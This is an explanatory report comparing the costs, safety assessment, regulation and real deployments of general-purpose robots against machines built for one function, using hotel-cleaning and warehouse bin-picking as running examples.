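In practice, specialised machines vary in price, so a buyer should add up the prices of the ones a general robot would replace. A robot vacuum is so cheap that the hotel should probably keep it even if it buys a general robot to make the beds. If nobody sells a suitable bed-making machine, s is the cost of developing one.

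### Robot prices

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. The 2025 figure agrees with the company's accounts. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) gives humanoid revenue of 868 million yuan for 2025. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025, all but 415 of them in 2025. Dividing the revenue by the 5,217 sold that year gives an average of about 166,400 yuan.

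But much of the 72% fall in the average price must come from selling smaller robots, rather than from price cuts on the same model. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that the company sold only five humanoids in 2023, all full-size H1s at nearly 600,000 yuan each, and introduced the smaller G1 the next year. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* gives starting prices of 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) for the G1 and 29,900 yuan for the R1 Air.

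Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told Hindustan Times that his laboratory bought a humanoid for around $1 million in the mid-2000s and that a comparable one now costs about $50,000. A robot that can do useful work may cost more. JPMorgan expects humanoids ready for supply-chain work to cost about $120,000, according to The Daily Upside's *Humanoid Robots Can Outrun Usain Bolt, But Complex Tasks Are Taking Longer*.

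Ordinary industrial robots are cheaper. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, valued installations at $16.7 billion in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). Its *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025) counted 542,000 robots installed in 2024. If both figures cover the same year, the average robot cost about $31,000.

### Installation and adaptation

The arm is usually a small part of the total cost. *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) quotes a robot maker as saying that integration costs four to five times as much as the robot. Integration means fitting the robot into a working production line, with its tools, safety equipment and software. A paper in the conference volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts the robot at a quarter of the total investment. For a $31,000 arm, these estimates give a total of between $124,000 and $186,000. In *Time and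 Money*, a manager at the robot maker Yaskawa priced a ready-made welding cell at about $150,000, which is within that range.

A specialised installation may therefore cost about $150,000, two and a half times the illustrative $60,000. HowToRobot's *Robot price* estimates yearly running costs at 10–12% of the initial equipment cost, which would bring the total to about $230,000 over five years. If G is Digit's five-year cost of $400,000, and we still assume that adapting it to each kind of task costs $20,000, the break-even point falls to two kinds of task. If the company needs three Digits, the break-even point rises to six.

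These results overstate the case for the general robot, because they assume that Digit can do any job an industrial arm can. A favourable price doesn't mean it can weld a car body. The older integration estimates are also rules of thumb, and nobody has published a reliable average for g.

Some parts of g are already cheap. Recording the 300 bed-making demonstrations discussed earlier would take about 15 hours of a worker's time, or roughly $460 at Agility's labour rate. Automating the recording doesn't necessarily save time. *SUN* (2026) describes a trained controller that collected demonstrations about ten times faster than human teleoperators across nine tasks. But the controller takes time to train, so on average it saved time only after about 513 successful demonstrations. A hotel that needs 300 would usually get them sooner from human teleoperators.

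AI models can also write the robot's programs. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), coding agents wrote and revised policies for simulated robots. Model fees for 25 runs ranged from $33 to $417, depending on the model, or about $1.30 to $17 per run. The simulator ran for 21 to 42 hours per run, and the fees leave out any AI calls the finished policies make. Even so, the fees are far below $20,000. If g remains high, the likely reasons are engineers' time, new grippers and testing on real machines.

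Huxiu reports that a robot from the Chinese company Robotera handled about 100 items an hour when it arrived at a logistics centre, and took half a year of adjustments to reach a skilled worker's 1,200. If two engineers, each paid $150,000 a year, did nothing else during that time, the adjustments cost $150,000. That would be hard to justify for one robot, but spread over a hundred robots doing the same work, it comes to $1,500 each.

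### The effect of working hours

Agility's plan assumes that Digit works 120 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours in five years. Customers can also rent the robot for $8,500 a month plus $25,000 for set-up, according to Khaberni's account of the same filing. Over five years, that comes to $535,000. The table shows how the cost per hour changes with the hours worked.

| Hours per week | Purchase | Rental |
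|---|---|---|
| 120 | $13 | $17 |
| 80 | $19 | $26 |
| 40 | $38 | $51 |

Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, arrives at the same $51 for a single shift. The $2 figure in his title leaves out most of the cost. *Robôs industriais podem custar de US$ 2 a US$ 40 por hora* (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026) attributes an estimate of $2 an hour to the consultancy Roland Berger, which counted energy, software, connection and scheduled maintenance but not the robot itself. Digit's yearly fee alone is nearly $6 an hour, even at 120 hours a week.

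Agility claims that a customer can recover the initial investment in about 1.1 years. Huxiu points out that this figure counts only the price of the robot. Including deployment and the yearly fee raises it to about 1.4 years. If the robot worked only one shift, the customer would not recover the money within five years, even if wages rose by 5% a year, as Agility assumes.

All these figures also count an hour of the robot's time as equal to an hour of a worker's. If Digit did half as much as a worker in an hour, $13 would buy the equivalent of only half an hour of human work. The Chinese company AGIBOT has proposed a measure that corrects for this. According to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*, it multiplies the number of active robots by their hours of autonomous work and by their output relative to a task benchmark. This is a better basis for a contract than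 hours switched on, provided the customer, not the supplier, sets the benchmark.

Seasonal work limits the hours a robot can work in a year. *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) proposes judging fruit-picking robots by cost per picked fruit, taking into account downtime and how much the robot is used during the harvest. A machine that only picks strawberries has a few weeks a year to earn back its price, so a general machine that could also prune or carry crates would have an advantage.

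### Failures and supervision

The cost of failures can outweigh everything else. In *CostNav*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2025) simulated robots delivering popcorn along city pavements and estimated the profit or loss from each trip. All seven navigation methods they tested lost money. CANVAS, a policy trained on demonstrations, completed 70% of deliveries properly, more than any other method, but lost $28.40 per trip. About half of that was the estimated cost of injuries to pedestrians. Another policy, NavDP, barely moved and completed no deliveries, yet it lost only $15.75 per trip.

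Selling more deliveries would not help here, because each one increases the loss. The numbers depend heavily on injury estimates that Kim and colleagues adapted from car crash data, so they don't show what real delivery companies lose. But they show why a buyer can't rank robots by success rate alone. In the hotel, a housekeeper loses two minutes when a robot misses a towel, but a flooded bathroom could cost more than the robot saves in a year.

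The cost of supervision is easier to estimate. Suppose Digit needs help twice an hour and each call takes a worker five minutes. At $30.50 an hour, this help adds about $5 to each hour of the robot's work, or $158,000 over the planned 31,000 hours. The Robot Report suggests assuming that a quarter of the original labour remains. In its example, two robots replace six operators who each earn $25,000, so the saving falls from $150,000 a year to $112,500.

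A general robot may meet more exceptions because it does more kinds of work. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) cites long-term studies in which staff used robots with a few simple, reliable behaviours for longer than robots with many features that often needed help. Remote workers can reduce the cost of handling exceptions. Hindustan Times reports that some companies pay people in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots. This works best for problems a person can solve through a camera, rather than physical tasks such as picking up a broken glass.

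### Calls to a general AI model

A robot that a general AI model directs throughout also costs money to run on every task. Bagherieh and colleagues estimated $1.39 per episode for Opus 5.5, which comes to about $1.68 per success once failed episodes are included. Amazon's workers stowed 243 items an hour, which at Agility's labour rate costs about 13 cents per item. In the warehouse, the model calls alone would therefore cost 13 times as much per item as the worker. In the hotel, the $14 per room calculated earlier is almost as much as the housekeeper costs. The hotel could afford to call the model once per room, for something unexpected.

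A cheaper model may not reduce the total cost. Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5 per input token (a small piece of text or image data), but its success rate was about 31 percentage points lower. Even if Haiku 5.5 were free, it would cost more overall than Opus 5.5 whenever a failure costs more than about $4.50, or about nine minutes of a worker's time. Model prices also don't closely follow ability. For example, Opus 5 costs 25% more per input and output token than the newer Opus 5.5.

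Long jobs can raise the price of each request. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra's input price doubles, and its output price rises by half, for requests over 272,000 tokens. A hotel robot that sends every image from the room with each request could reach that limit. It would be cheaper to start each activity afresh and pass on only a short record of what the robot has found.

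### Space and breakdowns

Five specialised machines need more floor space than one general robot. If each machine, general or specialised, occupies 15 square metres at $150 per square metre a year, space adds $11,250 to its cost over five years. Adding this to both s and G in the illustrative example lowers the break-even point from five kinds of task to just over four. The difference can be much larger in an existing factory. Volny's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that rebuilding a car plant for conventional automation often costs more than the machine, and that carmakers want humanoids mainly because they could work in halls designed for people.

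When a general robot breaks down, all its tasks stop. Whether this is worse than using several machines depends on how the tasks are connected. Suppose every machine is out of order 5% of the time. If five specialised machines do unrelated work, they will almost never all stop at once, whereas a single general robot would stop all five tasks 5% of the time. But if the specialised machines form a line in which each needs the previous one's output, the line stops whenever any of them does, which is about 23% of the time. Storing some unfinished work between the machines would reduce this downtime.

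General robots are also easier to replace, since one spare can take over any of their tasks, while five different machines may need five spares. The spare doesn't help if the fault is in the software they share, because a bad update could stop it along with every other general robot in the building.

### General software on ordinary arms

A company can benefit from general software without buying a general-purpose robot body. *Industrial Robot Integration*, a supplier's guide, attributes 10–20% of the cost of a robot cell to holding and presenting the parts, and 15–20% to installation and commissioning. If general software removed both costs entirely, it would save $37,500 to $60,000 on a $150,000 cell. The actual saving would be smaller, because someone still has to bolt the arm to the floor and test it. The company would also have to pay for the arm, its tools and the safety equipment.

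The larger saving comes when products change, which the simple break-even formula doesn't account for. *The State of Industrial Robotics* reports that even small changes to a line often require a specialist company to return. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey, finds the same concern about reprogramming costs in several studies. If each change costs $10,000 and a factory makes one a month, it will spend $600,000 on changes in five years, four times the price of the original cell.

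*Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest production run worth making:

smallest run = (fixed cost + cost of switching) / (price − cost of making one more item)

Suppose a production run has a fixed cost of $1,000, switching to a new part costs another $10,000, and each part sells for $2 more than it costs to make. The factory then has to make 5,500 parts to break even. If general software cuts the switching cost to $500, it has to make only 750. This arithmetic doesn't show that any current software achieves such a reduction, and a part that needs a new gripper would still be expensive to introduce.

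Small firms have the most to gain from a general system. According to the paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, they used 0.6 industrial robots per 1,000 employees, compared with 26.1 in large-scale industries such as carmaking, because their products vary and investment costs are high. A car plant that makes the same weld for years has little reason to pay for flexible software. A warehouse whose bins stay the same also has little reason to pay for it, unless the software also handles new items better.

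The hotel could put general software on two arms with a wheeled base and keep its ordinary vacuum for the floor. This would avoid paying for legs, but the short working day would remain a problem. Even if the machine never failed, at four rooms a day it could cost no more than about $111,000 over five years, including maintenance and supervision, to match a housekeeper on cost.

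## Showing that the robot is safe for the work it may be asked to do

Before a robot can save anyone money, its maker has to show that it is acceptably safe. Engineers ordinarily do this with a risk assessment, which starts from what the machine is for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out a typical procedure for manufacturers:

1. State the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse the maker can reasonably foresee.
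2. List the hazards, which are possible sources of injury, and the situations in which someone could meet them.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the injury and its probability.
4. Decide which risks need reducing.
5. Remove the hazard by changing the design. If that isn't possible, add protection such as a guard, and warn users about the risk that remains.

The manufacturer repeats these steps as the design changes, then tests the safeguards and documents that the machine meets the requirements.

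### The bin-picking arm

Suppose the warehouse arm's intended use is to move items of up to 5 kg between bins at a fixed station. The arm could hit someone, trap a hand or throw an item. The greatest risk is to a worker who reaches in to clear a jam. If one attempt in 200 causes a jam and the arm handles 224 items an hour, someone reaches in about once an hour, so even a small chance of injury each time soon adds up.

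The usual safeguard is a fence around the arm, with a gate that stops the arm when opened. The arm restarts only when someone presses a button outside the fence. To test the gate, an engineer runs the arm at full speed with the heaviest item, opens the gate and measures how long the arm takes to stop. The engineer also disconnects the gate's switch to check that a fault stops the arm too.

This protection works the same way whether a fixed program or a general AI model chooses the movements. Adding a new product, such as a shampoo bottle, doesn't require a new safety assessment if it weighs less than 5 kg. The main exception is goods that would endanger people even outside the fence, such as a can of solvent that the robot crushes, so the intended use has to exclude them. With those limits, the warehouse could switch to a much more general system without making its safety much harder to show.

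### The hotel robot

The hotel can't put a fence around its robot, because housekeepers work nearby and guests use the corridors. The robot could hit or trip someone, and its job also involves hot water, wet floors, broken glass and chemicals. Some hazards come from combining steps that are harmless on their own. Bleach and acidic limescale remover can each be used to clean a bathroom, but mixing them releases chlorine gas.

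The procedure still works if the hotel fixes the list of activities. The intended use could be the ten activities described earlier, in checked-out rooms, with two named cleaning products. Two products make one pair to check, and the hotel can choose two that don't react with each other. If the robot could use any of 20 products, there would be 190 pairs. A robot with 100 tasks would have 4,950 pairs of tasks. Most would be harmless, but someone would have to find the harmful ones.

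If the list of tasks is open-ended, the manufacturer can't complete the first step or the later ones that depend on it. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes a hypothetical care home in 2036 where a resident tells a humanoid to make the bed and bring water for some pills. If the robot accepts any request, someone could next ask it to bring the pills, and it might bring the wrong drug or dose, or give them to the wrong resident. The manufacturer can't estimate risks or test safeguards for a task nobody has identified. It also can't dismiss unexpected requests as misuse, because it can easily foresee that people will ask a talking robot for all sorts of things.

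The developer of the AI model usually can't supply the missing list of tasks. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that runs on the robot itself, as a core component for robotic systems and a general base for "a variety of tasks". The model also has limited ability to handle tasks unlike those in its training, so the company that builds the hotel robot still has to choose the tasks and assess them.

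### The rules in late 2026

Manufacturers often use standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which divides its robot standards largely by where the machine works. That makes the standards awkward to apply to a robot meant to work anywhere.

The main standard for factories and warehouses is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) published the current edition of its first part in February 2025. This part treats the robot as an incomplete machine, and a second part covers robot applications (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*). A maker can therefore already sell a general-purpose arm under this standard, but somebody has to assess what each customer does with it. The new edition also includes requirements for collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a workspace (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot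 safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). ISO excludes service robots that the public can reach from this standard, so it doesn't fit the hotel.

ISO 13482 is a better fit. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and its replacement will cover service robots in personal and commercial use, including their physical contact with people. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025, and ISO's page for the standard still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026. The draft excludes medical applications, so a robot that gave out pills might also need to meet other standards.

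Robots that must balance actively, such as most humanoids, can also fall over when the power stops. BSI, the British standards body, explained in a proposal that existing standards did not deal with this risk in industrial workplaces. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap, but it was still a committee draft in June 2026, and a second part on applications will follow. The draft does not cover robots in non-industrial places, such as a humanoid cleaning a hotel bathroom, or the hazards of handling acids.

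| Rule | Relevance to the two jobs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 | The warehouse arm | Current edition published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | The hotel robot | 2014 edition in force; replacement awaiting approval in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | A humanoid in the warehouse, but not in the hotel | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Both robots, if used in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
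| AI requirements to be added to that regulation | Either robot, if it uses high-risk AI | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

ISO is also drafting requirements common to industrial and service robots, which could make compliance easier for a company that sells one robot to both markets. The requirements were still a working draft in April 2026.

In the EU, the older Machinery Directive remains in force until 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document published after the EU amended the new regulation in July. Companies that build machines for their own use count as manufacturers, so the rules apply to a company like Amazon even if it never sells its robots. The regulation exempts household appliances covered by certain electrical-safety laws, so a robot sold only for homes may face different requirements from one sold to hotels.

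The Machinery Regulation has requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can work with some autonomy. Their control systems must not take them beyond their "defined task and movement space", and people must always be able to correct them. The machines also must not change their own settings or rules in a way that creates danger, even while they are learning. These requirements would probably apply to a robot that rewrites its own notes and code after each job, as AMP1+ does. It is less clear that they apply to a robot whose trained policy stays the same after sale.

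The EU has changed how its general AI law, the AI Act, applies to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the European Commission to write the relevant requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this should spare manufacturers from having to do two separate assessments, though the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

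Under the preamble to the July law, an AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. AI meant solely for automation or convenience doesn't count. A planner that chooses cleaning products for a general robot could therefore escape the stricter AI requirements, even though its mistakes could poison someone. The manufacturer would still have to assess the danger, because the Machinery Regulation also covers substances that a machine uses or creates.

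### A separate safety layer

Engineers usually deal with an unpredictable AI model by putting a simpler safety layer between it and the motors. When the model sends a movement command, the safety layer reduces the speed or force if either exceeds its limit, and blocks movement to positions outside the permitted area. Separate sensors detect people, and the layer stops the robot if someone comes too close.

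The distance at which it must stop can be worked out without any reference to the task. Suppose the robot and a person approach each other at speeds v and w. If the safety layer takes time t to react and the robot then slows at a constant rate a, they need to be at least this far apart when the sensors detect the person:

D = vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a)

The first two terms are the distance the robot travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the person travels in the same time. If the robot moves at 1 metre per second and the person at 1.6, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, D is 0.68 metres. If the robot moves at 0.25 metres per second instead, D falls to 0.27 metres. A real system would also need a margin for sensor errors and the length of the person's arm.

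An engineer can verify this layer by testing the highest speed, heaviest load and slowest reaction. The result holds for any task within those limits, so the manufacturer needn't test every movement a general model might generate. The Machinery Regulation also requires that a loss of power or network connection doesn't create a hazard, for example by making the robot drop what it is holding.

The safety layer loses much of its value if it depends on the model it is supposed to limit. Parada describes how Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and call a safety tool that stops the robot. This is a useful extra precaution, but the model won't call the tool if it misses the person. An independent sensor connected directly to the stop circuit would still work. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes combining safety reasoning in the model with lower-level systems for physical dangers such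 as collisions.

EU law gives manufacturers another reason to keep the safety layer simple. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess any system with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The requirement applies only to the safety system, so a general planner doesn't trigger it if other parts of the robot keep people safe.

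### Harmless movements with harmful results

A safety layer that limits movement can't detect that the robot is pouring acid into a toilet that already contains bleach, because the arm moves slowly, applies little force and stays within reach. Rachman and colleagues open with the example of someone asking a robot for a bath that is "nice and toasty". Turning the tap is easily within any force limit, but the water could scald an elderly person.

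The hotel can remove some of these hazards by design. It can give the robot only products that don't react with one another, in cartridges that fit one dispenser, and lock away everything else. It can also limit the water temperature. These measures work whatever the planner decides, but only against hazards the hotel knows about in advance, and it may not know that a guest has left bleach in the toilet or a used needle in the bed.

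A general model could make the robot safer than a narrow model would. A robot that can only follow a list may vacuum over broken glass, whereas one with broad knowledge might recognise the glass and call for help. Whether this makes the robot safer depends on how often it would do so.

### Tests of hazard recognition

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether AI models recognise dangers that depend on context. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which contained about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The researchers built it from real scenes and hospital injury reports, and used generative models to create more scenarios.

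Sermanet and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the benchmark on about 90% of questions based on injury reports, compared with 49.2% for random answers. Gemini scored 83.6% on the whole benchmark. The team also gave the models different sets of written rules, which it called constitutions. Gemini scored 87.6% on the injury questions with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and 90.9% with a set of rules from Anthropic, so the wording of the rules made only a modest difference.

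Both models are now old, and 90% agreement doesn't mean that a robot would cause harm in 10% of rooms. If one room in 200 contained a serious hazard, a hotel with 40 rooms would have one every five days, and a robot that missed 10% of them would miss one every 50 days. Whether that was acceptable would depend on the hazard, since missing a needle is much worse than missing a wet floor. The hotel would also need to know how many of the model's errors were missed dangers and how many were false alarms.

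Google released ASIMOV-2.0 in 2025 with broader coverage of rare injuries and three kinds of test:

| Part | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Injury | Judge the risk and severity of a situation described in text, and the consequences of an action |
| Constraints | Follow safety instructions for a particular robot, such as a limit on force or reach |
| Video | Recognise physical danger and its severity in a video |

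*ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* uses generative models to turn injury reports and safety rules into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. These are closer to a robot's work than written questions are, because a situation can change during a task, such as when a housekeeper walks into the room after the robot has started. But a generated video may lack the glare, blocked views and clutter of a real bathroom.

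*ARC* (2026), which proposes a system for governing robots, summarises three weaknesses found in these tests. Models understood danger better in text than in video or action. None reasoned well enough about the limits of a specific robot body. Smaller models that could run on the robot did worse than large cloud models, which is a problem because the robot may need to recognise danger when it has no connection.

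The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2. Parada says it tests whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. These are the right abilities to test for a robot that accepts spoken requests. Parada calls ER 2 Google's safest robotics model but gives no scores in the announcement, so a hotel can't tell from the claim alone how often the model would fail.

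Good scores would be more convincing on an independent test, because Google made both this benchmark and the robotics models it promotes with it. A robot may also recognise a hazard and still fail to avoid it. For example, its planner may correctly identify that two products react but direct the robot to the wrong bottle because the label faces the wall.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. If a model and a human supervisor each miss 10% of hazards independently, together they miss 1%. If both rely on the same badly placed camera, together they could miss nearly 10%. A hotel would get more protection from locking its chemical cupboard than from adding a second model that looks at the same images.

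### Approving tasks or approving limits

A company could ask for approval of one task at a time. The assessor would examine the robot making beds, then cleaning basins, and so on, and would check how these tasks affect each other. This gives specific evidence, but each new task requires more assessment. Adding window cleaning, for example, would mean assessing the risks of open windows, including those to people below.

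The alternative is to approve a general system within limits. A hotel robot might have permission to move dry, cool, blunt objects of up to 2 kg at low speed in empty rooms. It could then learn a new way to fold towels, or start collecting cups, without another assessment. But these limits would also let it move a bottle of pills or leave a towel on a heater. They therefore need to exclude certain objects and destinations, and a safety layer that measures only speed and force can't enforce those exclusions.

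The two approaches affect the cost of a general robot differently. In the earlier illustrative example, a general robot cost $200,000 plus $20,000 per kind of task, which made it cheaper than buying a $60,000 specialised machine for each kind once there were more than five. Suppose the price of each specialised machine already includes its safety assessment. If assessing the general robot costs $30,000 per kind of task, the break-even point rises to 20 kinds. If a single assessment of its limits costs $100,000, the break-even point rises only to 7.5. Approving tasks one at a time could therefore remove much of the financial advantage of a robot that learns new tasks cheaply.

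EU law is unclear about which of these approaches to use. The phrase "defined task and movement space" suggests that limiting movement alone is not enough, but the regulation doesn't specify how narrow a task must be. "Clean a checked-out room with these two products" might reasonably count as one task. If so, the manufacturer could assess the whole room once and let the robot vary its methods within it.

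Later changes are easier if the manufacturer planned for them. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A manufacturer that expects its robot to learn new tasks therefore has a reason to set broad limits at the start, but it must assess the risks of everything within them. *ARC* says that a good ASIMOV-Agentic score doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

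A fence and a weight limit already give the warehouse robot something close to general approval, although its job has little use for it. The hotel would gain more from a general robot, but it should ask for approval of the whole cleaning job in checked-out rooms, with a fixed list of chemicals and a rule to call a housekeeper about anything else. If a guest asks the robot to fetch some pills, it should refuse, even if it is able to fetch them.

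## Judging whether the industry has made the shift

A buyer can test a robot on one job. Someone judging the whole industry has to rely on what companies have deployed, sold and reported, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as evidence. If general systems were replacing machines built for one function, five signs should appear:

- One deployed system does several activities that affect one another, such as stripping a bed and then making it according to what it found.
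- Customers add new tasks without the robot maker's engineers.
- Customers who have run a pilot order more robots.
- People rarely have to help, either on site or by remote control.
- The maker's revenue comes from work the robots do, rather than from research laboratories or shows.

One system has to show all five. Three well-known products each showed something like one of them, and all three failed.

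### Baxter, Pepper and Everyday Robots

Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks co-founded, began selling Baxter in 2012 for $22,000. The company marketed it to small factories as a two-armed robot that could work beside people without a fence. Workers could teach Baxter a task by moving its arms and pressing a few buttons, so customers could add tasks without engineers, and did. But Baxter was slow, and the springs that made its joints safer also made them less precise. Many Baxters went to universities, while factories tended to choose simpler, more precise arms from rivals such as Universal Robots. Rethink closed in October 2018 after a plan to sell the company failed.

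SoftBank introduced Pepper in 2014 as a humanoid that could recognise emotions, and sold it to families and businesses. Shops and banks used it to greet customers, but it could do little with its hands beyond gesturing. Reuters reported in 2021 that SoftBank had stopped production the year before because of weak demand, after making about 27,000 units. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the whole industry's humanoid shipments for that half-year at just over 22,000. That is fewer than SoftBank's total for Pepper, so shipments on this scale don't prove that the robots are useful.

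Alphabet's Everyday Robots came closest to a general system. Alphabet announced the project in 2019, aiming to build robots that could learn to help people in everyday places. More than 100 of its one-armed, wheeled robots wiped tables, sorted rubbish and opened doors in Google's offices, but the project had no paying customers. Google also used the robots for SayCan. Alphabet closed the project as a separate business in early 2023 while cutting costs, and moved some of its technology and staff to Google's research teams.

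### Figure at BMW

In February 2025, Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of the company's humanoids was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. When Del Rey (2025) asked BMW about this for *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI…*, a spokesman said only one robot at a time was working at the plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and it was practising outside production hours. The robot later did the same task in live production.

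Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that, over the completed 11-month deployment, Figure 02 robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots were used. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 five-day weeks.

The robot loaded three parts per cycle, and BMW required a cycle time of 84 seconds. But 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours averages one cycle every 150 seconds. The robot may have been slow, or it may have spent part of that time waiting for the line. Figure also aimed for more than 99% correct placement and no interventions, but it does not report the results. It does report that the forearm was the component that failed most often.

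In all this work, the robot did one task, placing parts for ordinary industrial arms to weld. BMW Group (2026) called the pilot a success and announced a second project in June 2026. In this project, the newer Figure 03 takes unsorted parts out of containers and arranges them in a trolley, which another vehicle takes to the assembly line. A customer returning with a harder task is a better sign than any video. But BMW says development continues at both the plant and Figure, so the new task evidently needs engineers. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls the new work a first demonstration, and BMWBlog's *BMW's New Robot Is Sorting Car Parts in South Carolina* (2026) notes that BMW is still testing whether humanoids have a permanent place in its logistics.

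### Digit, NEO and other deployments

Agility's Digit has a longer record of paid work. Under a contract signed in June 2024, the logistics company GXO uses it to move containers of Spanx clothing onto a conveyor at a warehouse in Georgia. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* reports that Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers there, a total Agility announced in November 2025. That is roughly 200 a day over 17 months. One person moving a container a minute could move that many in about three and a half hours. The total also doesn't show how often people had to help.

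Robotics Press' *Figure AI* reports that Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company deployed seven Digit robots after a year-long pilot. The source is weak and the order is small, but an order placed after a year's trial is stronger evidence than a large order from a customer who has never used the robot.

A home robot has to do many activities from the start. 1X began taking orders for its humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, at $20,000 or about $500 a month. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can let a remote operator control it, which amounts to hiring a person to work through the robot. 1X can learn from the recordings. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO that month, a person controlled everything it did, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Rivière and Denain thought its plant-watering demonstration wasn't autonomous either. NEO may be better now.

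Tau Robotics sells a cleaning service rather than robots. It charges $60 an hour to have a humanoid clean homes in San Francisco, according to Hindustan Times. That is about twice the hourly labour cost Agility assumes for a warehouse worker, so customers may be paying partly for the novelty.

Some of the best evidence comes from less famous robots. Loki Robotics, which makes a one-armed wheeled robot, says it has run eight-hour cleaning shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months. The robot can carry a rubbish bag through a building, including by lift, and has loaded dishwashers in demonstrations. Of the work robots have been deployed to do, this is the closest to cleaning a hotel room. But the robot can't close the bag, it takes about ten times as long as a person, and Loki acknowledges that operators had to take over in many unusual cases.

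DYNA's towel-folding robots do much less but need less help. One folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour test, with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. In the company's three-month deployment for ten commercial clients, 99% of the towels passed the quality check. The battery maker CATL similarly uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed.

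The table applies the signs to these deployments. "Unclear" means that the published accounts don't settle the point.

| Deployment | Several interacting activities | Tasks added without engineers | More orders after a pilot | Few interventions | Revenue from work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure at BMW | No | No | A second project | Unclear | Terms undisclosed |
| Digit | No | Unclear | Yes, but few | Unclear | Yes |
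| NEO | Yes, with operators | Partly, through operators | Too early | No | Unclear |
| Loki's cleaner | Some | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| DYNA's folder | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

None of them shows all five signs. The robots that need the least help do only one activity, and those that do several still depend on remote operators.

### What companies install and ship

Machines built for one function are still spreading. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The federation expects annual installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

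Service robots work outside manufacturing, in places such as hospitals, hotels and warehouses. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that businesses bought almost 250,000 service robots in 2025, 47% of them for transport and logistics. It also reports sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 cm) for commercial and professional work. According to the report, most humanoid applications remain specialised and often require teleoperation. The service-robot figures cover 238 suppliers, and the federation doesn't scale them up to the whole industry.

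Other estimates for 2025 are higher, partly because they include smaller humanoids. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that the research firm Omdia put AgiBot's shipments at more than 5,100 and its market share at 39%, which implies a total of about 13,000. IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. Omdia estimated that Unitree shipped 4,200, but Unitree said in January 2026 that it had shipped more than 5,500. These estimates are good enough to show rapid growth, but not to rank competitors precisely.

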